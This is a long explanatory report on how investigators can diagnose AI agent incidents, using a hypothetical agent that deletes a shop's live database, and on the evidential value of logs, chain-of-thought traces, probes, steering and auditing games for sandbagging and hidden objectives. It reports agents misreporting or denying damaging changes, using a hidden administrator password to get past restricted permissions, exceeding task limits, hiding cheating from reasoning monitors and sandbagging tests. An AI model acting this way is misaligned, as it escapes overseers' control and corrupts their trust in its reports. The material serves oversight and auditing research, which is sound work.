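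The order of the questions matters because an early answer can make later ones unnecessary. If the log shows that an employee deleted the database by hand, investigators no longer need to examine the model.

*What happened.* An agent's own account is a poor substitute for the log. Kaya and colleagues gave small open-weight models database tasks with built-in hazards. When an agent made a damaging change, it failed to give a usable account at least a fifth of the time, usually because it ran out of turns before reporting. In at least 4% of the reports that agents did write, they overlooked or denied the change. Frontier models may well report more reliably, but an investigator cannot assume so in a particular case.

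The usual logs record actions well. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) tested what an investigator could recover from one sample record in each of six common agent log formats. The investigator could recover the action from all six, the agent's authorisation from five and the policy it acted under from three. None contained the model's reasoning in a usable form. These were illustrative samples that came with the analysis software, so real logs may hold more or less. When Solozobov applied the same method to public reports of the Replit deletion, the action was again clear, but the authorisation and the policy were missing.

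*Was it instructed?* The shop's employee knows what she typed, but the model may have received something else. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a case in which an agent called OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to a safety director at Meta. She attributed this to the agent losing her instruction to wait for approval when it summarised its conversation history. An investigator could check this explanation by comparing her original message with the summarised history, without access to the weights.

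The input may also contain instructions from someone else. Kaya and colleagues planted a malicious instruction in a customer-support note. Restricting the agent's permissions did not prevent every loss of original data, and on four of their database systems the planted instruction accounted for between a third and a little over half of the remaining losses. To catch both kinds of problem, Ezell and colleagues recommend separate logs for each component of the agent, such as its filters and the code that interprets its output.

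To find out whether an agent knew that a live database was off limits when it deleted it, an investigator can start with the agent's written reasoning. If the reasoning mentions the ban before the deletion, that is strong evidence that the agent had registered it. If the reasoning never mentions the ban, the agent may have overlooked it or taken it into account without writing it down. The developer could then rerun the same version of the model on the same input and let the investigator use a probe to look for signs of the ban in the activations. Even a clear signal would show only that the information was present, not that it affected the decision.

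Asking the agent for an explanation afterwards does not replace inspecting the original run. The agent no longer has the activations from that run, so it writes a new explanation from whatever text the investigator gives it.

To find out how often unauthorised deletions happen, the software firm can search its logs for others, and the investigator can rerun the shop's task many times on a dummy database. The test should closely match the shop's set-up. In Kaya and colleagues' trials with default permissions, the share that ended in permanent loss ranged from 3.0% to 16.8% across models, and from zero to 15% across database systems. A rate measured with a different database could therefore be far off, even for the same model.

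The grading rules and a sample of scored runs would show whether training rewarded careless deletion. For example, the developer might have given full marks on clean-up tasks whenever the test data was gone, whatever else the model had deleted. If earlier checkpoints rarely delete the live database and later ones often do, the rewards become a more likely cause. Stronger proof would require training a second model without those tasks, which would rarely be justified for one incident.

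Brundage and colleagues include samples of training logs and parts of the training data at AAL-2. Charnock and colleagues include a breakdown of the data at AL3 but do not mention records of rewards. They knew of no frontier company that had given outsiders more than AL1's outline of the data. Of the six questions, this is probably the one outsiders currently have the least chance of answering.

*Will the fix hold?* Some fixes work whatever the cause, and an investigator can check them without the developer's help. In scripted tests on four database systems, Kaya and colleagues found that the minimum backups recommended by the makers restored all the protected data. If the shop sets up such backups, it has less need to know why the model acted as it did, though the developer's other customers still need to know.

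Restricting the agent's permissions is less certain to work. Kaya and colleagues hid an administrator's password in a table, and in 24 of 4,032 trials with restricted permissions the agent found and used it, mostly after the database had refused a command. If the developer retrains the model instead, the investigator should test it on situations that the developer has not seen. Brundage and colleagues warn that a new tool or a looser filter can change a system's behaviour even when the model stays the same, so someone has to repeat the tests after such changes.

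### Asking for the wrong thing

An investigator who received only the weights of the shop's agent could run the model but could not reconstruct the incident. The weights do not record the employee's request, the agent's permissions, the commands it sent or what earned a reward in training. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of 487 public records, describes agent failures as failures of whole systems, which combine the model's behaviour with passwords, tools, untrusted content and delegated authority. At PocketOS, for example, the access key had wider powers than it needed, which no analysis of the weights would have revealed.

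Weights are also among the hardest kinds of access to obtain. Hurel and colleagues rate even read-only access to a model's internals as high-risk for theft and accidental leaks. An investigator who insists on the weights may negotiate for months and, even with them, be unable to answer three of the six questions: what happened, what the agent was told, and what training rewarded.

The opposite mistake is to accept too little access. A developer might offer the investigator an account on its public chatbot, which may run a newer version of the model and will lack the agent's tools, permissions and standing instructions. If the investigator got the chatbot to write a careless deletion command, that would show that the model can make such a mistake, but the shop's loss could still be due to a lost instruction, a planted one, excessive permissions or a badly designed reward. Varying the prompt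 helps only if the investigator can recreate the agent's circumstances, which requires the logs and settings.

### The case for proportionate access

Defenders of proportionate access think outsiders should get the access their question requires, for as long as they need it. Hurel and colleagues take this idea from computer security, where "least privilege" means giving each user only the permissions the job needs. Every extra account or copy is another thing to steal or leak. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and the full weights ended up on a public file-sharing network.

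Hurel and colleagues also argue that precise requests would get evaluators more access overall, because developers who can't tell which requests are dangerous tend to restrict them all. They therefore rated each type of access against several kinds of threat. They rated the ability to alter a model's internals as the riskiest, and queries and test results as the least risky overall, though no type was free of risk. The ratings, which they call indicative, come from workshops with experts, including some from AI companies, and Google supported the project.

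The developer can grant much of this access without handing anything over. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) discusses clean rooms (isolated environments for studying sensitive material), tiers of access for different auditors, and limits on time and the number of requests. In the shop's case, the developer could run the investigator's probe on its own machines and return only the results.

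European law has a similar test for outside research on online platforms. Under the Digital Services Act, researchers must show that the access they want is "necessary for, and proportionate to, the purposes of their research". *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites this as a precedent for checking whether AI assessors' requests for information are proportionate.

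The main objection to tailoring access to each question is that investigators often cannot know in advance what they will need. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues for agreeing broad access rights before a review begins, comparable to those of the developer's senior staff who do similar work. Otherwise the developer could restrict access just as a worrying finding emerged. The proposal still relies on logging and detecting unusual activity to catch evaluators who go beyond the agreed review.

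The objection is weaker if somebody independent decides what is proportionate than if the developer does, because the developer can define the question so narrowly that the answer is harmless. Brundage and colleagues want rapid mediation of disputes and think auditors should draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. An investigator of the shop's loss could reasonably start with the logs, provided the agreement already guarantees access to the reasoning, the model and the training records if the logs give a reason to examine them.

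Such a guarantee is useless if the evidence no longer exists by then. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers share redacted logs first but store the complete logs for an initial period, and extend it if an investigation needs more time. Developers should keep the model version and the relevant training records for the same period. If the software firm deletes the agent's full input while the investigator is still working through the database log, nobody will be able to rerun the incident to find out whether the agent had registered the ban.

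## Reading a model's reasoning as evidence

The database log can show that the online shop's agent deleted the live database, but not whether the agent was still aware of the employee's ban. The agent's written reasoning can settle that. It can also record a plan before the agent acts on it, and show what situation the agent thought it was in, such as a test.

UK AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra show how much reading a model's reasoning can change a diagnosis. UK AISI examined a group of runs that were especially likely to go out of bounds, taken from the simulated hacking exercises where Astra attacked outside projects. Astra considered the limits of the task in its reasoning in every one of these runs and still often went past them, so it had not just overlooked them. It often asked the user for permission (81%), but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some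 of these runs, Astra identified the messages as automated in its raw reasoning, according to OpenAI's system card. An investigator who saw only the actions might have supposed that Astra had mistaken an automated reply for consent.

A model's reasoning also records ideas it never acts on. In a sample of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs on hacking exercises like those behind the Hugging Face attack, 43% contained some speculation about whether other agents were present and how to contact them, compared with under 4% for Astra. An investigator who saw only the commands would have missed most of this speculation.

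OpenAI's tests indicate that a reader would notice many highly destructive acts from a model's actions alone, without its reasoning. Misconduct is harder to detect when it looks like honest failure. For example, if a model does badly on a test of dangerous abilities, its answers will rarely show whether it lacked the ability or held back.

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. This section is about the narrower question of how much of that an overseer can infer from the chain of thought.

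### Raw text and summaries

A summary of a model's reasoning may omit things the model wrote. If the shop received a summary that didn't mention the ban, the agent might never have written about it, or the summariser might have dropped it as a detail. Summarisers write for users who want to follow the agent's progress, and the clause that matters to an investigator may be one aside in several thousand words.

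Evaluators sometimes can't see a model's reasoning, or even a summary of it. During UK AISI's tests of Astra, the interface for ordinary users left out up to 80% of the reasoning summaries on long simulated hacking runs. UK AISI had intended to use those summaries for monitoring. Apollo Research had no access to the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, so it compared Astra's awareness of being tested with that of the older GPT-5.5 instead.

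An outsider may need the developer's help to understand a model's reasoning, even with the complete raw text. UK AISI found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than its predecessors. A reader can generally follow it, but phrases with no clear meaning have become more common. UK AISI expected context to explain some of these phrases, but not all, and had preliminary evidence that the reasoning becomes harder to read in the later turns of a long task.

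### Why the text should reveal anything

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that models that reason in human language give overseers an unusual opportunity to look for an intent to misbehave. They expected the method to miss some misbehaviour and recommended using it alongside other methods. They also warned that the opportunity might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

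Information passes through an ordinary model's layers in one direction only. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only through the text the model writes. Each pass allows a limited number of sequential steps, so a model has to write down intermediate results and read them back to solve a long problem. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to jotting down the working for a hard maths problem.

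If a model's written reasoning serves as its working memory, an overseer who reads it sees part of the computation. For this to hold, the task must be too long for the model to do in one pass, and the architecture must offer no other way for results from late layers to reach early ones. The model must use words in roughly their normal sense, so training must not have taught it to write for an audience. A model may also write down reasoning it doesn't need, out of habit. That text can be just as informative, but the model could lose the habit without becoming less capable.

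### Experiments on faithfulness

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reports what actually led to the answer. The usual test is to ask a question twice, the second time with a hint added, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and the researcher checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint. When Anthropic ran this test in 2025 on its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, both models usually left out the hints they had used. Models could often answer the questions without writing out much reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about long tasks.

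OpenAI's current tests include the same design. A second model, the monitor, reads what Astra wrote and tries to detect the planted influence. In other tests, the monitor tries to identify the method Astra used or predict whether Astra's code cheats. The score is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

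By this measure, Astra's reasoning was less revealing than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less of it, and sometimes little or nothing. Most, but not all, of the gap disappeared when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length. In one set of health questions, a planted opinion from a patient shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a rationale that seemed independent of that opinion. Astra's final answers, however, acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did.

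On programming tasks that no honest solution could pass, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary modular code, while Sol more often wrote that it was bypassing the constraint. OpenAI does not consider this proof of deliberate concealment. Still, an investigator who searched Astra's reasoning for words like "cheat" or "bypass" would miss workarounds of a kind that the same search would find in Sol's.

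The tests also support the idea that a model's reasoning is most revealing when the model needs it to complete the task. Across OpenAI's tests, monitors generally did better when the model wrote more. In a stricter experiment, OpenAI told Astra to secretly solve maths problems while it worked on a programming job. The problems took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to solve. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions always noticed the extra maths. On tasks that needed little writing, Astra could sometimes hide misbehaviour from a monitor of its reasoning when OpenAI told it to.

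For the shop, the reasoning is therefore better evidence of how the agent got around a permission barrier over forty steps than of why it typed one careless command.

### How training can spoil the evidence

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's attempts. If the grader penalizes plans to cheat that it reads in the model's reasoning, the model can raise its score by no longer cheating or by no longer writing about it. Training pushes towards whichever is easier to learn.

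Google measured this effect in a small training run that was not part of any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the result from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. While the grader could see the reasoning, signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26% in relative terms, and cheating-related vocabulary in the reasoning fell by 61%. The share of cheating that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant.

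The change makes a trace with no mention of cheating weaker evidence that the model didn't cheat. Suppose the model cheats in one run out of ten and its reasoning in honest runs never mentions cheating. If the reasoning also fails to mention cheating in 11.2% of the runs where the model cheats, a trace with no mention of it leaves a 1.2% chance that the model cheated. If that share is 36.4%, the chance is 3.9%. If it is 100%, the chance is still 10%, so the investigator has learned nothing from reading the trace.

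### The accidental grading at OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some graders had access to models' reasoning during training, including the reasoning of models it had already released. It discovered this by running a new system for detecting such mistakes on past training. OpenAI showed a draft of its analysis to Redwood Research, which published its own assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

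OpenAI concluded that the damage was probably small because access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its monitorability score. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, where the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the runs.

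Redwood mostly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused, but still worried about rare remarks. If the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected runs, and the grader penalized it only in those runs, this would involve about 15 training runs in a million (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake). The model might learn to leave out those remarks while the rest of its reasoning, and hence its monitorability score, stayed the same. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed something of this kind at perhaps 3%.

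Whether such weak pressure could have an effect depends on the total amount of training, which OpenAI treats as a trade secret. Even a small fraction of an enormous training run may exceed the amount used in most published experiments on the subject. OpenAI ran its own experiments, nearly all with more affected samples than any released model had, and found that the properties it measured held up. Redwood found this convincing for those properties but not for rare admissions of bad intent, which might respond differently.

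The review also shows how much a reader's judgement of the analysis depends on trusting OpenAI. The analysis looks very reasonable if readers assume that the facts OpenAI left out are favourable, but the reviewer wrote that it is "absolutely not convincing" if they assume that OpenAI chose its evidence to reassure them. Redwood's questions prompted OpenAI to add important information before publication, which is a modest point in favour of outside review.

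According to Redwood, Anthropic also accidentally let graders see the reasoning in 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood criticised the company's procedures but noted that Anthropic relied little on readable reasoning when it argued that the risks were low. The same mistake would do more harm to a safety argument that depended on the reasoning.

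Keeping graders away from the reasoning may not be enough. Redwood points out that companies sometimes train new models on the outputs of old ones, which could pass on a habit of leaving things out, and that rewarding polished answers can also change the reasoning. It thinks either effect could plausibly matter more than the small amount of accidental grading.

OpenAI's models have also become better at shaping their reasoning on request. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that frontier models were bad at this. Six months later, Astra was much better. When OpenAI asked for reasoning in a particular form, such as alternating capitals or avoiding certain words, Astra complied in 60.9% of chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. GPT-5.6 Sol managed this in 16.1% of cases, and GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%. OpenAI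 was fairly confident that graders had put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning while this skill grew. The tests measure what a model can do when told to, not how often it does so unprompted.

Further training may reverse some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for carrying information about the model's own output. This stage improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less revealing. It uses no monitor, so the model has no direct incentive to fool one. But reasoning can predict an answer well without giving the real cause, so an inspector would want to repeat the hint tests afterwards.

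### Reasoning that never becomes text

Every language model does some of its work without writing it down. Inspectors need to know how much, and the answer has changed quickly. UK AISI tests this by giving models mathematics competition problems and allowing them no written working. In its tests before Astra's release, Astra solved half of the problems rated at 30.9 minutes of human work, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved half of those rated at 3.6 minutes. UK AISI cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, UK AISI's December report puts Astra at about 40 minutes of a strong student's time and the best of the earlier models at about 6.

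In one example from OpenAI's card, the company asked Astra a trivia question and told it to think about anything else. Astra's reasoning trace described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and Astra then gave the right answer. Recalling a fact doesn't require written reasoning, so the trace contained no evidence of how the model reached its answer.

The mechanism behind this ability is less certain than the ability itself. Shortly before the release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that Astra used "recurrent depth", a design in which the model passes its activations through the same block of layers several times before producing the next piece of text. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, cites studies in which such models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, which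 explains the design's commercial appeal.

Looping could leave an inspector with less written reasoning to read. Suppose a problem takes 1,000 steps in sequence and the model can do 100 in one pass. It needs ten passes, so it has to write down at least nine intermediate results. If looping raises the limit to 200 steps per pass, it needs to write down only four. The inspector loses more than half of the written results, and the remaining ones are further apart.

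OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. He wrote that the depth of its computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. Hashim takes this to mean that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. Raschka, who doubts parts of the original report, points out that reusing layers does not by itself suppress the chain of thought, and that a larger ordinary model can also do more computation between words.

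The limit on depth is less reassuring in some recurrent designs. To save memory, these designs let the early passes on a new word use stored results from the late passes on previous words. Late results can then reach early passes without becoming text, so the words could in principle be filler. OpenAI did not say in its system card whether Astra works this way.

The primary sources therefore show that Astra can do much more without written reasoning than its predecessors, but not how much of this comes from recurrence. OpenAI was "quite confident" that architecture did not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that unwritten reasoning improves with some architectural changes and as the underlying model gets better at predicting text. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is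 bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link with text prediction and wants every frontier company to publish how the two are related in its own models. If the link holds generally, ordinary progress will make written reasoning less revealing even at companies that avoid recurrence.

This is why critics worried about the precedent as much as about Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and called for an industry standard. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to report on monitorability. OpenAI's card did report the decline in detail. In it, the company promised not to accept further losses beyond some limit without new ways to show that its models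 behave well in unfamiliar situations, but it did not specify the limit.

Incident investigators mainly lose evidence about short decisions. An agent that deletes one database may be able to consider and dismiss a ban on doing so without writing anything, while an agent that spends days breaking into another company's systems still has to write down much of its planning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected in May.

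### Why companies keep the raw text private

Rivals can train a cheaper model on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. Written reasoning is especially useful for this because it shows the steps as well as the answer. Kahn reports that the US government and American companies have accused Chinese companies of copying reasoning this way. A company that fears this has a commercial reason to hide its model's written reasoning and to welcome an architecture that produces less of it.

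The other argument for keeping raw reasoning private is about safety. Raw reasoning can be rude, confused or alarming. If every customer could read it, the developer would be tempted to train it to look presentable, and that kind of pressure spoils it as evidence. A developer that keeps the text private can leave it as it is.

Both arguments are much weaker against showing the raw text to an inspector than against showing it to everyone, because an inspector is not a competitor and doesn't need the text to be polite. The developer can let the inspector read the text on the developer's machines and prevent bulk copying. Brief quotations in a public report probably give a rival little to train on, although OpenAI restricted what METR could quote in its report on the Hugging Face attack.

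The safety argument also depends on the company not training on the model's reasoning. At OpenAI and Anthropic, graders read private reasoning for some time before the companies noticed. Keeping the reasoning private removes one temptation to train on it, but only the training records can show whether anyone did. A company that uses this argument to withhold its models' reasoning from the public therefore has more reason to open those records to an auditor.

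Withholding the text can also make incidents harder to investigate. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' reasoning had been one of the only ways for OpenAI and outside evaluators to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack.

### Rules for weighing a trace

1. Ask for the raw text from the original run, with the inputs and actions beside it. A rerun produces new reasoning, which may differ even if the model does the same thing. An investigator who has only a summary should write "the summary does not mention the ban" and leave open whether the agent did.

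2. Treat a mention of the ban before the deletion as stronger evidence than silence, or than a mention afterwards.

3. Before drawing anything from silence, find out how much the model can do without writing. One way is to run similar tasks with a known influence planted in them and count how often the reasoning mentions it. If it does so in 90% of cases, silence is informative. If it does so in 30%, silence means little, and an empty trace means almost nothing.

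4. Do not take a stated reason for the cause without testing it. If the agent wrote that it deleted the database because the disk was full, free some space and see whether it deletes the database just as often in repeated runs.

5. Check the wording against the actions. "Tidying the configuration" may describe the removal of a safeguard. Where the two conflict, the log decides what happened, and the conflict is itself a finding.

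6. Ask the developer in writing whether any grader had access to the reasoning during training, in what share of runs, and how the company checked. Ask the same about earlier models whose outputs went into the training data. "We do not train on reasoning" describes a policy, and both companies that reported accidental grading discovered it only when they looked.

7. Compare models only on reasoning of similar length. A newer model that mentions fewer bad intentions may be better behaved, or may simply write less.

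8. Have a second person read unclear passages without knowing the first reader's interpretation, and ask the developer's staff about terms that might be internal jargon. If the meaning remains uncertain, quote the passage, say so, and do not rest a finding about intent on it.

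## Measuring a model's internals, and what that adds

If the shop's agent deleted the live database without mentioning the employee's ban, the activations from a rerun may still show whether it had registered the ban. The techniques for interpreting activations support quite different claims, and experiments have produced conflicting results on how often any of them reveals something that clever prompting would have missed.

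### Training a probe

A probe is trained on examples with known answers. For the shop, the inspector could write several hundred clean-up tasks in two versions, one that puts the live database off limits and one that doesn't, and run the model on all of them. At a chosen layer and word, the activations form a list h of several thousand numbers. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight from a list w, adds up the results, and adds a constant b, which gives the score w · h + b. Training adjusts w and b until the tasks with the ban score high and the others score low. The inspector then checks the probe on tasks it was not trained on, picks a threshold, and applies the probe to the rerun of the incident.

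A high score shows that the activations in the rerun resemble those from the tasks with a ban. The resemblance could come from something trivial, such as a longer prompt or the word "live", so the inspector should also try tasks that mention the live database but permit its deletion. If those score low, the inspector can reasonably write that the model had registered the ban. A low score in the rerun is weaker evidence that it hadn't, because the model may represent the ban at another layer or in a form that a weighted sum can't detect.

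False alarms matter more when the inspector scans many runs. Suppose a probe catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest replies, and one reply in a thousand is a lie. Out of a million replies, it flags 950 lies and 9,990 honest replies, so only about 9% of the flags are correct. The probe is useful for choosing which transcripts to read, but a flag alone isn't enough to conclude that a particular reply is a lie.

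### Reading features

A probe can find only what the inspector thought to look for. An inspector with no hypothesis can search the activations for features, which are patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts. Single units rarely correspond to such concepts, because models represent more concepts than they have units. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains how researchers address this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few patterns from a very long catalogue. Its training balances keeping the sum close to the original activations against having few patterns active at once.

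Researchers name each feature after the texts that activate it most, often with an AI system's help. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model from 2024, and Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

In the shop's case, the inspector would list the features that were active just before the deletion. A feature labelled "instructions to leave production systems alone" would be a good lead but not proof, because the label is someone's interpretation of a sample of texts. The absence of such a feature would prove little, because the sum of the features never reproduces the activations exactly, and the concept may be in the part that the autoencoder leaves out.

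Some newer tools translate activations into sentences. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, describes one that Anthropic built by training an earlier version of the model to do this. The tool's output can contain fabrications, so Anthropic gives weight to a concept only if it appears in the output consistently across many positions in the text.

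In *Claude Knows When You're Testing It*, jeibros describes how researchers tested a similar tool more thoroughly. The tool detected unspoken awareness of being tested in under 1% of real conversations and in 16% to 26% of transcripts from safety tests. The signal dropped when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic, and it moved in the expected direction when they altered the activations directly. If the tool's answers had been fabricated, any of these checks could have revealed it.

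### Changing the activations

To find out whether the information a probe or feature reveals affects the model's behaviour, the inspector has to change that information and run the model again. In the simplest method, called steering, researchers record the average activations on two sets of prompts that contrast in some concept, then subtract one average from the other to get a vector v. During a new run, they add a multiple of v to the activations h, giving h + αv. A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative α weakens it. Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and Claude began to bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

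Steering has also produced safety-relevant results that few people would have guessed from the transcripts. *White-Box Interpretability* reports that strengthening vectors for positive emotions in Mythos Preview increased destructive actions, while strengthening those for negative emotions reduced them.

In the shop example, the inspector could run the clean-up task 200 times unchanged and 200 times with the model's representation of the ban weakened. If the deletion rate rose from 5% to 40%, the ban had been preventing deletions in many runs, and the inspector would then need to find out why it failed in this one. If the rate stayed at 5%, the model may have represented the ban without this affecting what the agent did. The inspector should also do another 200 runs with a random vector of the same size added, because any large disturbance can change a model's behavior.

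Steering a model can produce false evidence. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) steered models towards honesty and found that the models often admitted to faults they didn't have. An inspector who gets a confession this way needs to confirm it by other means.

### Fine-tuning to draw out hidden abilities

Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. If a model does badly on a test of hacking skill, an inspector can fine-tune it on a worked solution and test it again. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) used a single solution from a stronger model. One example can't teach a model much about hacking, so a large improvement suggests that the model already had the skill.

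The improvement shows that the model can do at least this well, but not that it was hiding anything, because honest models improve too. In these experiments, an ordinary small model gained 10 percentage points on a set of reasoning tasks after one example. Most models learned to play tic-tac-toe almost perfectly because their opponent always made the same moves, so they could copy a winning game.

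The example also has to come from the right kind of task. Fine-tuning on other tasks didn't reliably expose a model that was sandbagging on only one, and training against refusals exposed none of the sandbagging models. An inspector who doesn't know which kind of task a model is sandbagging on may have to fine-tune it on every test in the suite.

### Games with a known answer

In a real audit, nobody knows what the auditors missed. Researchers avoid this problem with auditing games, in which one group plants a fault in a model and another tries to find it.

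In the best-known auditing game, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how it was graded and to conceal this aim (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). Three of the four teams that investigated it found the hidden objective. The fourth team could use the model only through an ordinary programming interface, without its weights or training data. According to Amodei, some of the successful teams made good use of interpretability tools.

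This result, which advocates of white-box access often cite, supports outside-the-box access just as well. The losing team lacked both the training data and the weights, so its failure doesn't show which of the two mattered. The failure of a single team is also limited evidence.

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at UK AISI, ran a harder game in which some of the models were harmless. Their red team prepared five open-weight models. Two, Cedar and Oak, were sandbaggers trained to imitate a much weaker model. Cedar did this on a wide range of tests unless the prompt contained a password, and Oak only on hacking exercises. The red team gave two of the harmless models odd habits to attract suspicion.

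A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and probe activations, then another 80 in which they could also fine-tune the models.

| Model | What it was | Blue team's confidence that it was sandbagging | The same, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
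| Baobab | Harmless, with a habit of double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, with a habit of switching languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless copy of a weak model, padded with layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

The blue team judged one model correctly before fine-tuning and two afterwards. It probably exaggerated its confidence, because the rules required at least 90% confidence on the sandbaggers to win. Even so, it wrote after the first phase that Cedar was the only model fit for deployment.

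Most of the early mistakes came from black-box evidence. Yew behaved just like a small model that the team knew to be harmless, but the team expected better performance from a model of Yew's apparent size and concluded that its failures were deliberate.

The probes had pointed to the right answer on Cedar. The team had trained them on cases where it told each model to play an honest or a dishonest character. Cedar scored high across many tests, more consistently than any other model. The team gave this little weight because it couldn't be sure the probes measured deception. For instance, they also responded to double negatives, which made Baobab look guilty.

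One check that worked was telling each model to underperform and seeing whether the probe's score rose. It didn't rise on Oak, so the team rightly discarded that probe. On Cedar, the same kind of check wasn't enough to make the team trust the probe, and Taylor and colleagues doubt that any amount of checking would have made the evidence indisputable.

Fine-tuning on one worked example per test exposed Cedar's sandbagging. The blue team ran out of time to try this on Oak, but when the researchers did so later, Oak's hacking score rose by about 35 points. That rise overstated Oak's sandbagging, since giving Oak its password raised the score by only 13 points. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use this kind of fine-tuning to remove possible sandbagging, but they are more cautious about using it to prove that a model sandbagged.

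The results come from one blue team and ten models, counting those in a trial game, so they are weak evidence of how often each method works. The red team had also directly trained models to sandbag, as a malicious developer might. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons might reveal this in its chain of thought, or it might resist fine-tuning.

### An automated investigator

AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI investigator, so researchers can repeat the search thousands of times. Sheshadri and colleagues, most of them connected to Anthropic, implanted one of 14 hidden behaviours in each copy of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. The behaviours included a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. For each behaviour, they combined two methods of implanting it with two methods of training the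 model to deny it, which produced 56 models in total.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The three most successful tools were all black-box, and each used another model to write many varied prompts. Giving the target raw text to continue, without the usual chat format, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Having it write the user's next message gave 53.2%, and supplying the first words of its answer gave 51.6%. Without the automatically varied prompts, the same three methods did no better than chat.

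White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. Steering towards honesty was the worst tool overall, with a success rate of 22.3%, because false confessions led the investigator to pursue faults that didn't exist.

Some gains were much larger than the average. In one version of the model that was biased against AI regulation, the investigator found the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with a tool that describes activations in words. But two of the black-box tools each led to 15. No white-box tool helped to find the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. However, when the target had to write users' messages, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the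 behaviour.

AuditBench is strong evidence that deeper access to a model does not always reveal more. Part of the shortfall, however, seems to come from the investigator, Haiku 4.5, which was a small model even in 2025. In one case, the model under investigation passed impossible coding tests by writing the expected answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder turned up a feature about the format of programming problems, which was an excellent clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. A stronger investigator might use such clues better. On the other hand, behaviours implanted by a short, narrow fine-tuning tend to leave readable traces in the activations, so they may have been easier to find with white-box tools than behaviours in a frontier model would be.

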